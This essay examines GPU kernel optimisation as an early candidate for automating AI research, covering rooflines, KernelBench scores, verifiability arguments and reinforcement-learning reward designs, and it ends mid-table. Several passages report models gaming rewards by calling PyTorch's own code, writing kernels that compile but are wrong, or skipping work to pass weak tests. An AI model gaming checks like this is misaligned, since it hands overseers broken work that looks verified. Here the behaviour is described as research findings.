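# Performance engineering as an early target for automating AI research

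## What performance engineers do in AI research

Performance engineering means making a program run faster on the hardware it already has. In artificial intelligence, these programs either train a model (fit its parameters to data) or run the trained model (inference). The faster program must still compute the same results, apart from rounding differences small enough for its users to accept. Most of this work involves programs that run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Much of it consists of writing faster kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication.

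A computer can check a new kernel by comparing its output with the old kernel's, and can time both, often within minutes. Few other parts of AI research can be scored that quickly. Many researchers therefore expect AI systems to take over performance engineering before the rest of AI research, and some would treat success there as an early sign of wider automation.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

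Most AI researchers write in PyTorch, a Python library in which one line stands for one operation on a large array of numbers. For each line, PyTorch calls a ready-made kernel. The arrays sit in the GPU's main memory, which is large (80 GB on some of NVIDIA's A100 chips) and slow. A much faster and far smaller memory sits next to the arithmetic units. To add two numbers, the chip has to fetch them from main memory and then write the result back. For simple operations, these transfers take nearly all the time.

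Suppose a program multiplies each number in a 4 GB array by a constant, then replaces every negative result with zero. The array holds one billion numbers of 4 bytes each. If each operation runs as a separate kernel, each kernel reads 4 GB and writes 4 GB, so 16 GB cross the memory connection in total. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) puts the bandwidth an A100 achieves in practice at about 1.5 terabytes a second, so moving the data takes 10.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes well under half a millisecond, because it is only two billion operations and NVIDIA rates the chip at 19.5 trillion a second.

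Fusing the two operations means writing one kernel that reads each number, does both steps and writes the result once. This kernel moves 8 GB in 5.3 milliseconds, twice as fast as running the operations separately, and does the same arithmetic. Storing each number in 2 bytes instead of 4 halves the traffic again and cuts the time to 2.7 milliseconds, but the numbers carry fewer digits, so someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

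Lower precision can also speed up the arithmetic itself. Recent NVIDIA chips have Tensor Cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices at once. One PyTorch setting, TF32, sends ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplications through them at slightly reduced precision. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the speedup at up to eightfold for large multiplications, with negligible loss of accuracy.

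Tiling helps when a program needs the same numbers many times. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices uses each number in 4,096 sums. A kernel that fetched each number from main memory every time it was needed would move about 550 GB and take more than a third of a second, though the chip's automatic caches would avoid some of that traffic. A tiled kernel copies square blocks of the matrices into fast memory and uses each number there for many sums. Blocks 128 numbers wide cut the traffic 128-fold to 4.3 GB, which takes 2.9 milliseconds to move. The arithmetic takes about 7 milliseconds at the chip's ordinary rate, so memory no longer limits the kernel's speed.

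### The roofline

These sums give a floor under the running time of any kernel:

time ≥ the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate)

Engineers call this limit the roofline, after the shape of its graph. A kernel is memory-bound if its minimum runtime is set by the bytes it must move, and compute-bound if it is set by the operations it must do. On the figures above, an A100 can do about 13 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. The fused kernel does a quarter of an operation per byte, so it is memory-bound by a wide margin.

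The roofline is useful because it gives a floor on runtime that depends only on the task and the chip, whereas a speedup also depends on how slow the old code was. Agarwal and colleagues calculated this floor for the step in training that updates a model's parameters. Their model had 14.7 billion parameters, and each update moved 6 bytes per parameter, or 88 GB in total. At roughly 1.5 terabytes a second, that should take 59 milliseconds. They measured 56, which is about as close as an approximate bandwidth allows, so the step can't be made much faster unless it moves fewer bytes.

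A fair roofline counts the bytes the task requires. If it instead counted the bytes each kernel moves, the two separate kernels in the example above could each run at full memory bandwidth and appear optimal, even though together they take twice as long as necessary.

### Where the work falls in a research project

An AI research project roughly consists of choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, making it run fast, running it, interpreting the result, and scaling the idea up to larger models. Projects repeatedly return to earlier stages. Performance engineers make the code run fast, and they do so again during scaling, when wasting even a few percent of a large cluster is expensive.

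*KernelBench*, a post from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a typical case. A researcher with a promising new attention mechanism can easily prototype it in PyTorch, but the prototype runs five times slower than ordinary attention. Weeks of kernel writing follow, and then more time goes to edge cases and numerical instabilities. According to the PyTorch team's *KernelAgent* post, an experienced engineer profiles the kernel, reads the hardware counters to find the bottleneck, fixes it, and profiles again. This process usually takes days or weeks.

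Performance engineering also affects other stages of research. New model designs have had none of the kernel tuning that established ones have received over years, so, as the Scaling Intelligence Lab pointed out, a good new design can lose a comparison because its kernels are poor. Faster kernel writing would let researchers judge more ideas fairly, though they would still have to come up with the ideas.

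FlashAttention is the standard example of how long expert work can take to arrive. Attention is the central operation of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and it scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text against every other. A text of 32,768 tokens gives a table of about a billion scores, which takes up 2 GB at 2 bytes each, and a model computes many such tables. A plain implementation writes each table to main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention computes the scores in tiles instead. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search for attention kernels, explains that FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running sum, so it never stores the full table. This shifts the limit on speed from memory bandwidth to arithmetic.

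FlashAttention came out in 2022, five years after the Transformer. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that FlashAttention-2 lost 47% of its hardware utilization when moved from the A100 to the H100, a chip of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The fix was an entirely different algorithm, FlashAttention-3, which came out about two years after the Hopper chips. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), the version for the next generation, Blackwell, followed in March 2026.

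Performance engineers redesign attention kernels for new GPU generations because the parts of a chip don't all speed up equally. According to the *FlashAttention-4* post on Tri Dao's blog, Blackwell's Tensor Cores are 2.25 times as fast as Hopper's, but the units that compute exponentials, which attention also needs, are no faster, so the exponentials became a bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 therefore computes some of them with a polynomial approximation on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, and it reaches 71% of the chip's peak rate.

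These gaps are in calendar time, so they are a poor measure of hours of labour. Some of the first five years presumably passed before anyone thought of the method. But the gaps do show how scarce the skill was, even for an operation that every large language model depends on. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* that kernels are often so closely tied to one chip and one workload that engineers can reuse little of them elsewhere.

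### KernelBench, then and now

Ouyang and colleagues built KernelBench to measure whether language models could do this work. It has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations that invite fusion, and 50 complete network designs. In each task the model receives working PyTorch code and has to return a faster replacement. A program runs both versions on five random inputs, compares the outputs and times them. The score is called fast_p:

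fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds p) ÷ (all tasks)

The speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the new kernel's. fast_0 is the share of kernels that are correct, and fast_1 is the share that are both correct and faster than PyTorch. If a model writes 250 kernels, of which 200 are correct and 50 of those are also faster than PyTorch, its fast_0 is 80% and its fast_1 is 20%.

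Scores were poor in February 2025. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two strongest models in the test, had a fast_1 of 12% on single operations, 36% on chains and 2% on complete networks. Ten rounds of revision using error messages and timings raised those figures to 43%, 72% and 18%. A few generated kernels were much faster than PyTorch's code. For example, to multiply a matrix by a diagonal one, PyTorch's code built the whole diagonal matrix, including the zeros, while a generated kernel just scaled each row and ran 13 times faster.

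Correctness was the first problem to be solved. The PyTorch team reported in its *KernelFalcon* post that its agent system, whose code it publishes as KernelAgent, had produced correct kernels for all 250 tasks. (An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop: it edits code, runs it, reads the result and tries again.) The team gave no speeds at that point, and it relied on tests that the language model had written itself.

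The new version of KernelAgent follows a performance engineer's routine. Some agents profile the kernel and diagnose the bottleneck, others try several fixes in parallel, and they keep notes from each round for the next. On the 100 single-operation tasks, PyTorch's KernelAgent post reports an average speedup of 1.56x over torch.compile, PyTorch's own automatic optimizer, with faster kernels on 65 tasks. It also reports 89% of the roofline on an H100. That figure is the share of peak throughput each kernel reached, so it doesn't penalize a kernel for moving more data than the task requires.

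One of the team's examples, multiplying a very wide matrix by a vector, shows how much a reported speedup depends on the baseline. KernelAgent cut the time from 9.52 milliseconds to 1.95, which is 4.9 times as fast as the system's own first attempt but 1.07 times as fast as torch.compile, which took 2.09 milliseconds. The first attempt used 18.5% of the memory bandwidth, so moving the same data at full bandwidth would take about 1.8 milliseconds, and there was little left to gain. The same language model without hardware measurements or parallel search got no faster than 3.20 milliseconds.

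Other groups have since reported results that look hard to reconcile. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to write kernels, and its kernels beat torch.compile on nearly every task. Zhang and colleagues found that no general-purpose model they tried matched PyTorch on average.

| Source | System | Tasks | Baseline | Correct | Faster than baseline | Speedup |
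|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | CUDA Agent | all 250 | torch.compile | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 on average |
| Dai and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | all 250 | torch.compile | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 247 | PyTorch with TF32 on | 96–99%, by level | about half | 0.88 on average |
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 56 single operations | fastest of three PyTorch timings | 91.1% | 39% | 1.235, median of the faster kernels |

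Much of the disagreement comes from the set-up. Dai and colleagues let their agent test and revise for up to 200 turns, while Zhang and colleagues gave each model a single turn and kept the best of five samples. The baseline matters just as much. Under KernelBench's standard protocol, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.43 over PyTorch. When Zhang and colleagues switched on TF32 for PyTorch and added hidden tests to catch kernels that skipped the work, the same kernels averaged 0.88. It seems that current models nearly always write a correct kernel for these tasks, but that beating well-configured PyTorch still takes either special training or an agent with time to measure and revise.

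Benchmark makers have moved to harder targets. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) takes 235 problems from 124 AI models and measures kernels against the hardware limit. By November 2026, the agent system in *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) had produced correct kernels for all 235 problems, with a 4.40x speedup over the reference code on the 209 that have public leaderboards. The system ran more than a thousand agents at once, and Dumoulin found that the search was limited by how fast it could take reliable measurements.

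The speedup from a better kernel depends on how much of a program's running time it affects. Agarwal and colleagues profiled language models on the A100 and found that 80 to 86% of inference time went to matrix multiplication and FlashAttention, which they counted as already optimal. New kernels of the kind they tested could affect only 9 to 17%. For a recommendation model, the share they could affect was 58%. But a kernel is optimal only for a particular chip at a particular time, and a new generation of hardware can make further improvement possible. On Blackwell, for example, FlashAttention-4 ran up to 1.3 times as fast as the version of NVIDIA's own library that its developers first compared it with.

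All of this concerns one of the seven stages of research. It leaves open why AI might automate this stage before the others and, if it does, how much we could learn from that about the other stages, which include choosing the question, designing the experiment, and knowing which results to believe.

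## The theoretical case: fast, cheap and checkable feedback

The main reason to expect AI to automate performance engineering before other research is the feedback the work gives. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Engineers know the goal before they start: the same outputs in less time.
2. A reference program defines the right outputs. It is the slow code that already works, so nobody has to write an answer key.
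3. The score is a number, so a program can rank any two correct kernels.
4. A trial takes minutes on one chip.
5. Trials don't depend on one another, so 1,000 chips can run 1,000 of them at once.
6. The score can keep rising. A kernel that saves 5% of the time leaves room for one that saves 10%, until the roofline gets in the way.

If these conditions hold, AI developers can get better kernels in two ways, neither of which needs a person to judge the attempts. They can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means letting a model attempt thousands of tasks and adjusting its parameters to favour whatever scored well. Or they can leave the model as it is, generate many kernels with it and keep the fastest correct one.

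### Wei and Karpathy on verifiability

Jason Wei and Andrej Karpathy, both AI researchers, published general versions of this argument in 2025. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but a finished one is quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some proposals take far longer to check than to make, such as Wei's example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which would take years to test on the general population.

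Wei argues in the "verifier's law" that training AI to do a task gets easier in proportion to how easily its results can be checked, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check. Wei considers a task verifiable if it has five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and checks can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them. Kernel writing has all five, except that compiling and timing a kernel can take minutes.

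Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones were easy to verify. But Wei also observes that a benchmark lacking most of the properties that make a task easy to verify would struggle to become popular. With so few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, the record can't show that verifiability made the difference. Wei argues more persuasively that when checks are quick and informative, a neural network can take many training steps and learn a lot from each.

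The law also covers search without training. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by repeated guessing and checking, as "overfitting" to a single problem. That is acceptable if the problem is valuable enough, though it would be a failure in ordinary machine learning, where the goal is to do well on new problems. Similarly, a kernel that is fast only on one chip and for one matrix size is worth having if a company runs that multiplication all day.

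In *Verifiability*, Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s. He argues that the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job then was whether someone could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, his predictor is whether a model can practise the job. Practice needs a setting that is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Kernel writing meets these conditions easily. For tasks that don't, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned elsewhere carry over. Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with work that combines real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that by 2026 Karpathy thought AI could eventually automate almost everything and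 that verifiability mainly determined the order.

If models get good at kernels because kernels are easy to check, their high scores are weak evidence that automation will spread to research that is hard to check. The evidence would be stronger if skill at kernels carried over to the rest of research, but neither Wei nor Karpathy gives a reason to expect that.

### The mathematics of searching with a checker

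Suppose each attempt has probability p of producing a kernel that is correct and fast enough, and that attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that writes a good kernel in 2% of its attempts (p = 0.02) has a 98.2% chance of writing at least one in 200 attempts (k = 200), because the chance that they all fail is 0.98^200, or 1.8%. At five minutes per attempt, 200 attempts take about 17 hours on one chip or five minutes on 200 chips.

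A good kernel among 200 attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage (the share of problems that at least one attempt solves) from precision (how often one can pick out the correct attempts). On a set of real software bugs that came with tests, 250 attempts raised an open model's coverage from 15.9% to 56%, and the tests identified the successes. On mathematics problems with no automatic checker, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised a small model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the usual ways of choosing a final answer, such as taking the most common one, gained at most about one percentage point in accuracy, from 40.5% to 41.4%, and still chose a wrong answer on most problems.

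The formula also overestimates success across a set of tasks when p varies a lot between them. Ouyang and colleagues drew 100 kernels per task from DeepSeek-V3. On KernelBench's short chains of operations, the share of tasks with a correct kernel faster than PyTorch rose from 4% with one attempt to 37% with 100. If p had been 4% on every task, the formula would give 98%. But p is close to zero for some tasks. On 34 of the single-operation tasks, all of them convolutions, the model never wrote a correct kernel in 100 tries.

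Now suppose the checker makes mistakes. It passes every good kernel, but it also passes a fraction f of the bad ones. Then

share of passing kernels that are good = p ÷ (p + f × (1 − p))

If 1% of bad kernels pass (f = 1%) and 2% of attempts produce a good one (p = 0.02), 200 attempts will produce about four good kernels and 196 bad ones, of which about two pass. A third of the passing kernels are then broken, which is bad but manageable. If good kernels are a hundred times rarer, the search needs 20,000 attempts for the same 98% chance of finding at least one. It still produces about four good kernels, but about 200 bad ones also pass, so only 2% of the passing kernels are good. This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so using more computing power to run more of them can't raise it.

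Kernel search has a further problem, because it keeps the fastest kernel that passes the checker, and a kernel that skips some of the work tends to be very fast. If any bad kernel that passes beats all the good ones, the search succeeds only when it finds a good kernel and no bad one passes. With a 2% chance of producing a good kernel on each attempt and a checker that passes 1% of bad kernels, the chance of success peaks at 39% after about 55 attempts. By 200 attempts it has fallen to 14%, compared with 98% for a perfect checker.

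Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in ordinary programming. They took programs that had passed a benchmark's tests and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' programs failed the hidden tests more often, so some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, show why retrying until a program passes the tests can backfire. They classed 58% of the problems as easy, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% rate. The tests caught three quarters of the wrong programs. On these numbers, if the first attempt fails the tests, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%. After two failures, a third program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right.

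### How feedback compares across research

Testing an idea about model design or training data is far slower. Suppose a modest test of a new way to filter training data means training a small model for two days on 64 GPUs. One trial takes 3,072 GPU-hours, while a five-minute kernel trial takes a twelfth of a GPU-hour. Two hundred of the filtering trials would take one GPU about 70 years.

Noise increases the number of runs the comparison needs. Two training runs with the same recipe end with slightly different scores because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 points on some test and the new filter adds 0.2 points. To make the measured gain about twice its standard error, the researcher needs 18 runs with the filter and 18 without, which take 110,000 GPU-hours to test one idea. By contrast, a 2-millisecond kernel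 can run 1,000 times in two seconds, so averaging out the noise in its timing takes very little compute.

Even a clear result on a small model may not hold for a large one, and an idea that does hold may not matter much. Researchers have no agreed measure of importance. They rely on judgment for both questions and later check only some of those judgments, if any. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei describes spending a month testing what each instinctive decision in a single project had contributed.

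The ratings below are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Activity | Delay | Cost of one trial | Noise | Clarity of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a faster kernel | minutes | one chip, briefly | low; timings are cheap to repeat | high: same outputs, less time |
| Fixing a bug that existing tests catch | seconds to minutes | very low | low | high, if the tests are thorough |
| Making a whole training run faster | hours | many chips at once | moderate | high: same training result, less time |
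| Tuning the settings of a small model | hours | a few chips | moderate | fairly high: a better score on a fixed test |
| Testing a design or data idea | days | tens or hundreds of chips | high compared with typical gains | partial: small-scale gains may not last |
| Explaining a surprising result | days to months | several new experiments | high | low: researchers may disagree on what settles it |
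| Choosing a research question | months to years | a whole project | very high | very low: no agreed score |

By this argument, fixing bugs and tuning settings look nearly as suitable for early automation as kernel writing. Some performance engineering looks less suitable, because each trial of a speedup to a whole training run uses many chips.

These ratings can also change. Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to verify, such as writing thorough tests for a coding problem. An AI company could likewise test every new idea in a standard small-scale experiment. But the experiment would sometimes pass bad ideas, and good ideas are rare. If one idea in a hundred helps large models, and the experiment passes all of those but also one in ten of the others, only about 9% of the ideas that pass are good. Someone would still have to pick those out or pay for large runs on every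 idea that passed.

### Is a checker enough?

The most serious objection is that a checker can identify a good kernel but can't produce one. If p is zero, more attempts don't help, and p depends on what the model has already learned. Brown and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of older models, on competitive programming problems and got no correct solutions in 10,000 attempts per problem. They suspected that the models had been trained on too little code.

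Expert kernels are scarce in training data. Ouyang and colleagues noted that CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, makes up 0.073% of one popular collection of code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) compared a collection of 96 million Python samples with a collection of 18,162 kernel samples, some of them generated by a compiler. Companies keep most of their best kernels private. Compilers can generate more examples, but a model trained on them learns to copy the compiler, which it is usually supposed to beat.

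New chips make the shortage worse because little code exists for them yet. Even chips of the same generation differ. Tehrani and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's B200 and RTX 5090 are both Blackwell chips, but of the two, only the B200 has special hardware for moving blocks of data.

Training on scored attempts is also harder when successes are rare. If every attempt at a task fails, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. With 16 attempts per task, a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts gets at least one success on 28% of tasks, while a model that succeeds on 0.01% gets one on only 0.16%. Tehrani and colleagues started from GPT-5 because it could already write some working kernels, and training raised the share it got right in a single try from 43.7% to 77.0%. When they tried smaller open models, the rewards soon stopped rising.

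Sceptics add that Anthropic still hires performance engineers and that people have beaten AI in open kernel contests. The hiring is weak evidence, because a company with good kernel-writing agents still needs people to decide which kernels matter, and it may want more engineers if each one gets more done.

The contests are better evidence, and one of them also offers a partial reply. In *GPU Kernel Scientist* (2025), Andrews and Witteveen used a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models to enter a contest on AMD's MI300, a chip with far less documentation than NVIDIA's. The system submitted small test programs and worked out from the errors how the chip's matrix units behaved. Its final kernel took about 450 microseconds, against 850 for the PyTorch reference and 5,000 for a plain translation into AMD's language, HIP. The human winner's kernel took 105 microseconds. The top eight entrants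 had access to a real MI300, while the system had only timings from the contest's server, one submission at a time. Thin documentation slowed the system down, but running tests on a chip can supply some of the missing information.

Newer models have done better on newer chips. In May 2026 a University of Washington team won a first prize for kernels on NVIDIA's Blackwell in a contest with 245 submissions. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that no human wrote or edited any of the kernel code, and that in the winning entry the agent also chose the strategy. The contest was for AI-generated kernels, so the prize doesn't show that agents can beat human experts. Another entrant, syhya (2026), found that a fully automated search produced slower kernels overall than a version with human help, and on two tasks its kernels were slower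 than the existing library.

So the scarcity objection was largely right about the models of 2024 and early 2025. It is weaker now because current models write correct kernels for most standard tasks, so p is no longer close to zero for those tasks. It still applies when the goal is exceptional speed on an unfamiliar chip. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* reports that reinforcement learning increased the share of a model's HIP kernels that were correct, but that a meaningful speedup over PyTorch would require much deeper knowledge of the hardware.

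A score showing that a kernel is slow is also a poor guide to what to try next. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a benchmark of 176 tasks on six GPUs, found that models mostly made local repairs when they revised their kernels after feedback. These repairs helped with code that didn't compile, but much less with code that ran slowly.

In *Auto-research with codex*, an amateur's account of a June 2026 contest, sankalp describes the same difficulty with a stronger agent. Using OpenAI's Codex to speed up a standard matrix calculation, sankalp made over 1,500 submissions in 14 days, or roughly one every 13 minutes. The average time fell from about 419,000 microseconds for PyTorch's own routine to 1,805, which earned 12th place out of 183. Below 3,000 microseconds, though, the agent kept tuning small variants of one idea. New approaches usually scored worse at first than the polished old one, so comparing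 every candidate with the current best discarded them too early. Keeping three to five candidates alive helped, as did having a human suggest directions. Even with an excellent checker, choosing what to try next took something like research judgment.

That qualifies the premise that the score can keep rising, but the weakest of the six premises is that a reference program defines correctness. The checker compares a kernel with the reference on only a few inputs, although the reference gives the right output for all of them. The search therefore favors any kernel that is right on the tested inputs and gains speed by being wrong on others. Zhang and colleagues reran KernelBench's tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers, and found that shortcuts of this kind affected 11.6% of problems. In the calculation above, even a 1% error rate was enough to ruin a search with 200 attempts per task.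 The problem can be fixed quickly, since testing a kernel on more inputs takes seconds of computing time, whereas a stricter test of a data idea requires another large training run.

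## Training experiments: rewarding models for fast, correct kernels

Since 2025, several groups have tested the theory by training models on kernel tasks and rewarding correct, fast code. Their results show how much a model can learn from feedback that is easy to obtain, and give some evidence on whether the skill is useful for anything besides the kernels in the training set.

### One training step

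All of these groups use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One step goes roughly like this:

1. The training program gives the model a reference program, usually in PyTorch, and asks for a faster replacement.
2. The model writes several kernels for the same task, often 16.
3. A checker compiles each kernel.
4. It runs the kernels that compile on random inputs and compares their outputs with the reference's.
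5. It times the correct ones several times each.
6. A formula turns each outcome into one number, the reward.
7. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the kernels that beat the group's average and less likely to write the others.

Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, published a reward with all its weights:

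- if the kernel doesn't compile: reward = −3
- if it compiles but passes only a fraction p of the tests: reward = −2 × (1 − p)
- if it passes every test: reward = log₂(S), limited to between −0.5 and 4, minus 0.5 × v

Here S is the original program's running time divided by the kernel's, and v is the standard deviation of the kernel's running time divided by its mean, so a kernel with unsteady timings gets a slightly lower reward. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of speed adds one point. Because of the upper limit, speedup beyond 16 adds no further reward, so one abnormal timing can't dominate the training.

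Suppose the original takes 12 milliseconds and the model writes three kernels:

| Kernel | Outcome | Reward | Relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | doesn't compile | −3 | −1.24 |
| B | passes 4 of 5 tests | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | +0.04 |
| C | passes all tests in 3 ms, with v = 0.04 | log₂(4) − 0.02 = 1.98 | +1.21 |

The last column follows group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the update rule that Mahmud and several other teams use. It subtracts the group's average reward (−0.47) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (2.03). The update makes the model more likely to write C and less likely to write A. It also makes B very slightly more likely, even though B is wrong, because B's reward is above the group's low average. Once most attempts are correct, the same kernel will fall below average and the update will make it less likely.

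Oddly, the formula rewards some incorrect kernels more than correct but slow ones. A correct kernel that takes more than 1.41 times as long as the original hits the lower limit and earns at most −0.5, which is less than Kernel B earns despite failing one test in five.

Mahmud and colleagues add a second reward that doesn't require timing the kernel. They train a small neural network to tell the fastest quarter of kernels from the slowest, then use it to score features of the code, such as whether neighbouring threads read neighbouring memory addresses. Without this reward in training, the average speedup on KernelBench fell from 6.41x to 4.3x.

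### Getting a signal to learn from

Weak models often fail every attempt in a group, which leaves them nothing to learn from. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) first tried a model with 7 billion parameters, but it failed to learn and mostly collected rewards by calling PyTorch's own code. They then switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model with 32 billion parameters.

Other groups also used small models but first trained them to imitate examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, had GPT-5 spend five rounds on each of 8,000 tasks, and trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters to copy those sessions before training them with rewards. The kernels were in Triton, a GPU programming language that looks like Python and hides some of the hardware's details. Guo, Lin and Yang (2026), in *DRTriton*, started with 2,026 examples of single operations. They then trained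 their 7-billion-parameter model on programs with one operation, then two, then five, moving to the next level once the model got half of a held-out set right.

A third remedy is partial credit. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, trained a model to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Their reward gives 0.02 for code that passes a first inspection, 0.15 for compiling, up to 0.60 depending on the share of tests passed, 0.13 for passing them all and up to 0.40 for speed. Partial credit can backfire. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels just for compiling, the model produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

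Liu, Xu and colleagues describe a subtler problem with rare successes. The group's average reward includes the successful attempt's own reward, so a lone success produces a smaller update than it should. The update shrinks by a sixteenth in a group of 16, and by half in later rounds of revision, when perhaps only two attempts are still running. They fix this by comparing each attempt with the average of the others.

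### Credit for drafts that lead somewhere

Engineers revise kernels many times, and a bad first draft can lead to a good final version. Rewarding each draft only for its own quality would discourage such drafts. Baronio and colleagues let the model revise each kernel over four rounds, and rewarded each round with its own score plus the scores of later rounds, using a discount factor of 0.4 per round. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup, and a wrong one scores 0.

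Suppose the first draft fails and scores 0, the second is correct and as fast as PyTorch and scores 1.3, and the third is correct and twice as fast and scores 2.3. The first draft earns 0 + 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3 = 0.89, despite being wrong. The second earns 1.3 + 0.4 × 2.3 = 2.22, and the third earns 2.3.

Training the model to revise its kernels made them faster but didn't help it solve more tasks. When allowed to revise, both this model and a version trained only on single attempts solved 82% of the test tasks, but the average speedup was 1.10 for the model trained to revise and 0.85 for the other.

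Baronio and colleagues also compared ways of dividing 128 kernels per task. Sixteen chains of eight successive versions reached the speedup of 1.10, while 128 separate first attempts reached only 0.65. This qualifies the premise that trials don't depend on one another. A company can run first attempts on as many chips as it likes, but each revision has to wait for the previous result, and much of the speed in this experiment came from revisions.

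Zhou and colleagues had to assign credit over much longer sessions. They split each session into segments and rewarded each segment with the average of the final score and the change in score during that segment, so breaking a working kernel lowered the model's reward. On Ascend chips, the trained model solved 35 of 100 KernelBench tasks that chain operations together, while a model they trained with a single reward at the end of each session solved 19.

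### Noisy timings and trivial gains

Short kernels are hard to time because the fixed launch overhead obscures the differences between them. When Tehrani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5 to write Triton, they therefore dropped training tasks whose reference code ran for less than a millisecond. They also dropped tasks whose reference code ran for more than a second.

Dai and colleagues found a further problem with rewarding raw speedup when they trained CUDA Agent. Some tasks allow huge speedups and others hardly any, so the easy tasks dominate the training. They replaced the raw speedup with a reward that has four levels: −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it also takes at least 5% less time than PyTorch's default mode, and 3 if it beats torch.compile by the same margin as well. This raised the share of KernelBench tasks on which the model beat torch.compile from 60.4% to 96.8%.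 The average speedup over torch.compile also rose, from 1.25× to 2.11×, even though the new reward gives no extra credit for beating torch.compile by more than 5%.

Models do settle for small improvements under other rewards, which Liu, Xu and colleagues call "lazy optimization". During their training, the share of kernels that matched PyTorch's speed kept rising, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps. In one case, the model replaced a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch, so its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time. A better solution to the same task fused the operations into kernels that accounted for 86%.

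They addressed this by adding the percentage of running time spent in the model's kernels to the reward, and by discarding every training sample in which it was below 30%. On the chains of operations, reinforcement learning as a whole raised the share of the 8-billion-parameter model's kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch from 5.6% to 20.0%.

Training can collapse even with a good reward, as Dai and colleagues' first run did after 17 steps. CUDA code is so rare in ordinary training data that the model gave some of the necessary tokens a probability of about one in a billion. When probabilities are that small, slight rounding differences between the software that generates text and the software that updates the model become large relative errors. Dai and colleagues fixed this by first training the model on single attempts and then having it imitate its own successful sessions.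 It then trained stably for 150 steps.

Baronio and colleagues found an early warning sign of the same problem. QwQ-32B always started its reasoning with "Okay," until about 40 steps into training, when it began to use openings like "Okay Amigos". About 15 steps after such openings became more common, its output turned to nonsense.

### What the training achieved

Here too the results depend heavily on the baseline. TorchInductor, the compiler behind torch.compile, fuses operations and is usually harder to beat than PyTorch's default eager mode. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared the same models' kernels with both. On the chains, 25.6% of the 14-billion-parameter model's kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as eager PyTorch, but only 1.9% were that much faster than torch.compile. GPT-5's share fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. So a user could have had most of the sizeable gains over eager PyTorch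 by switching on the compiler.

Each row below compares a model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Source | Starting model | Test | Baseline | Correct | Faster than baseline | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
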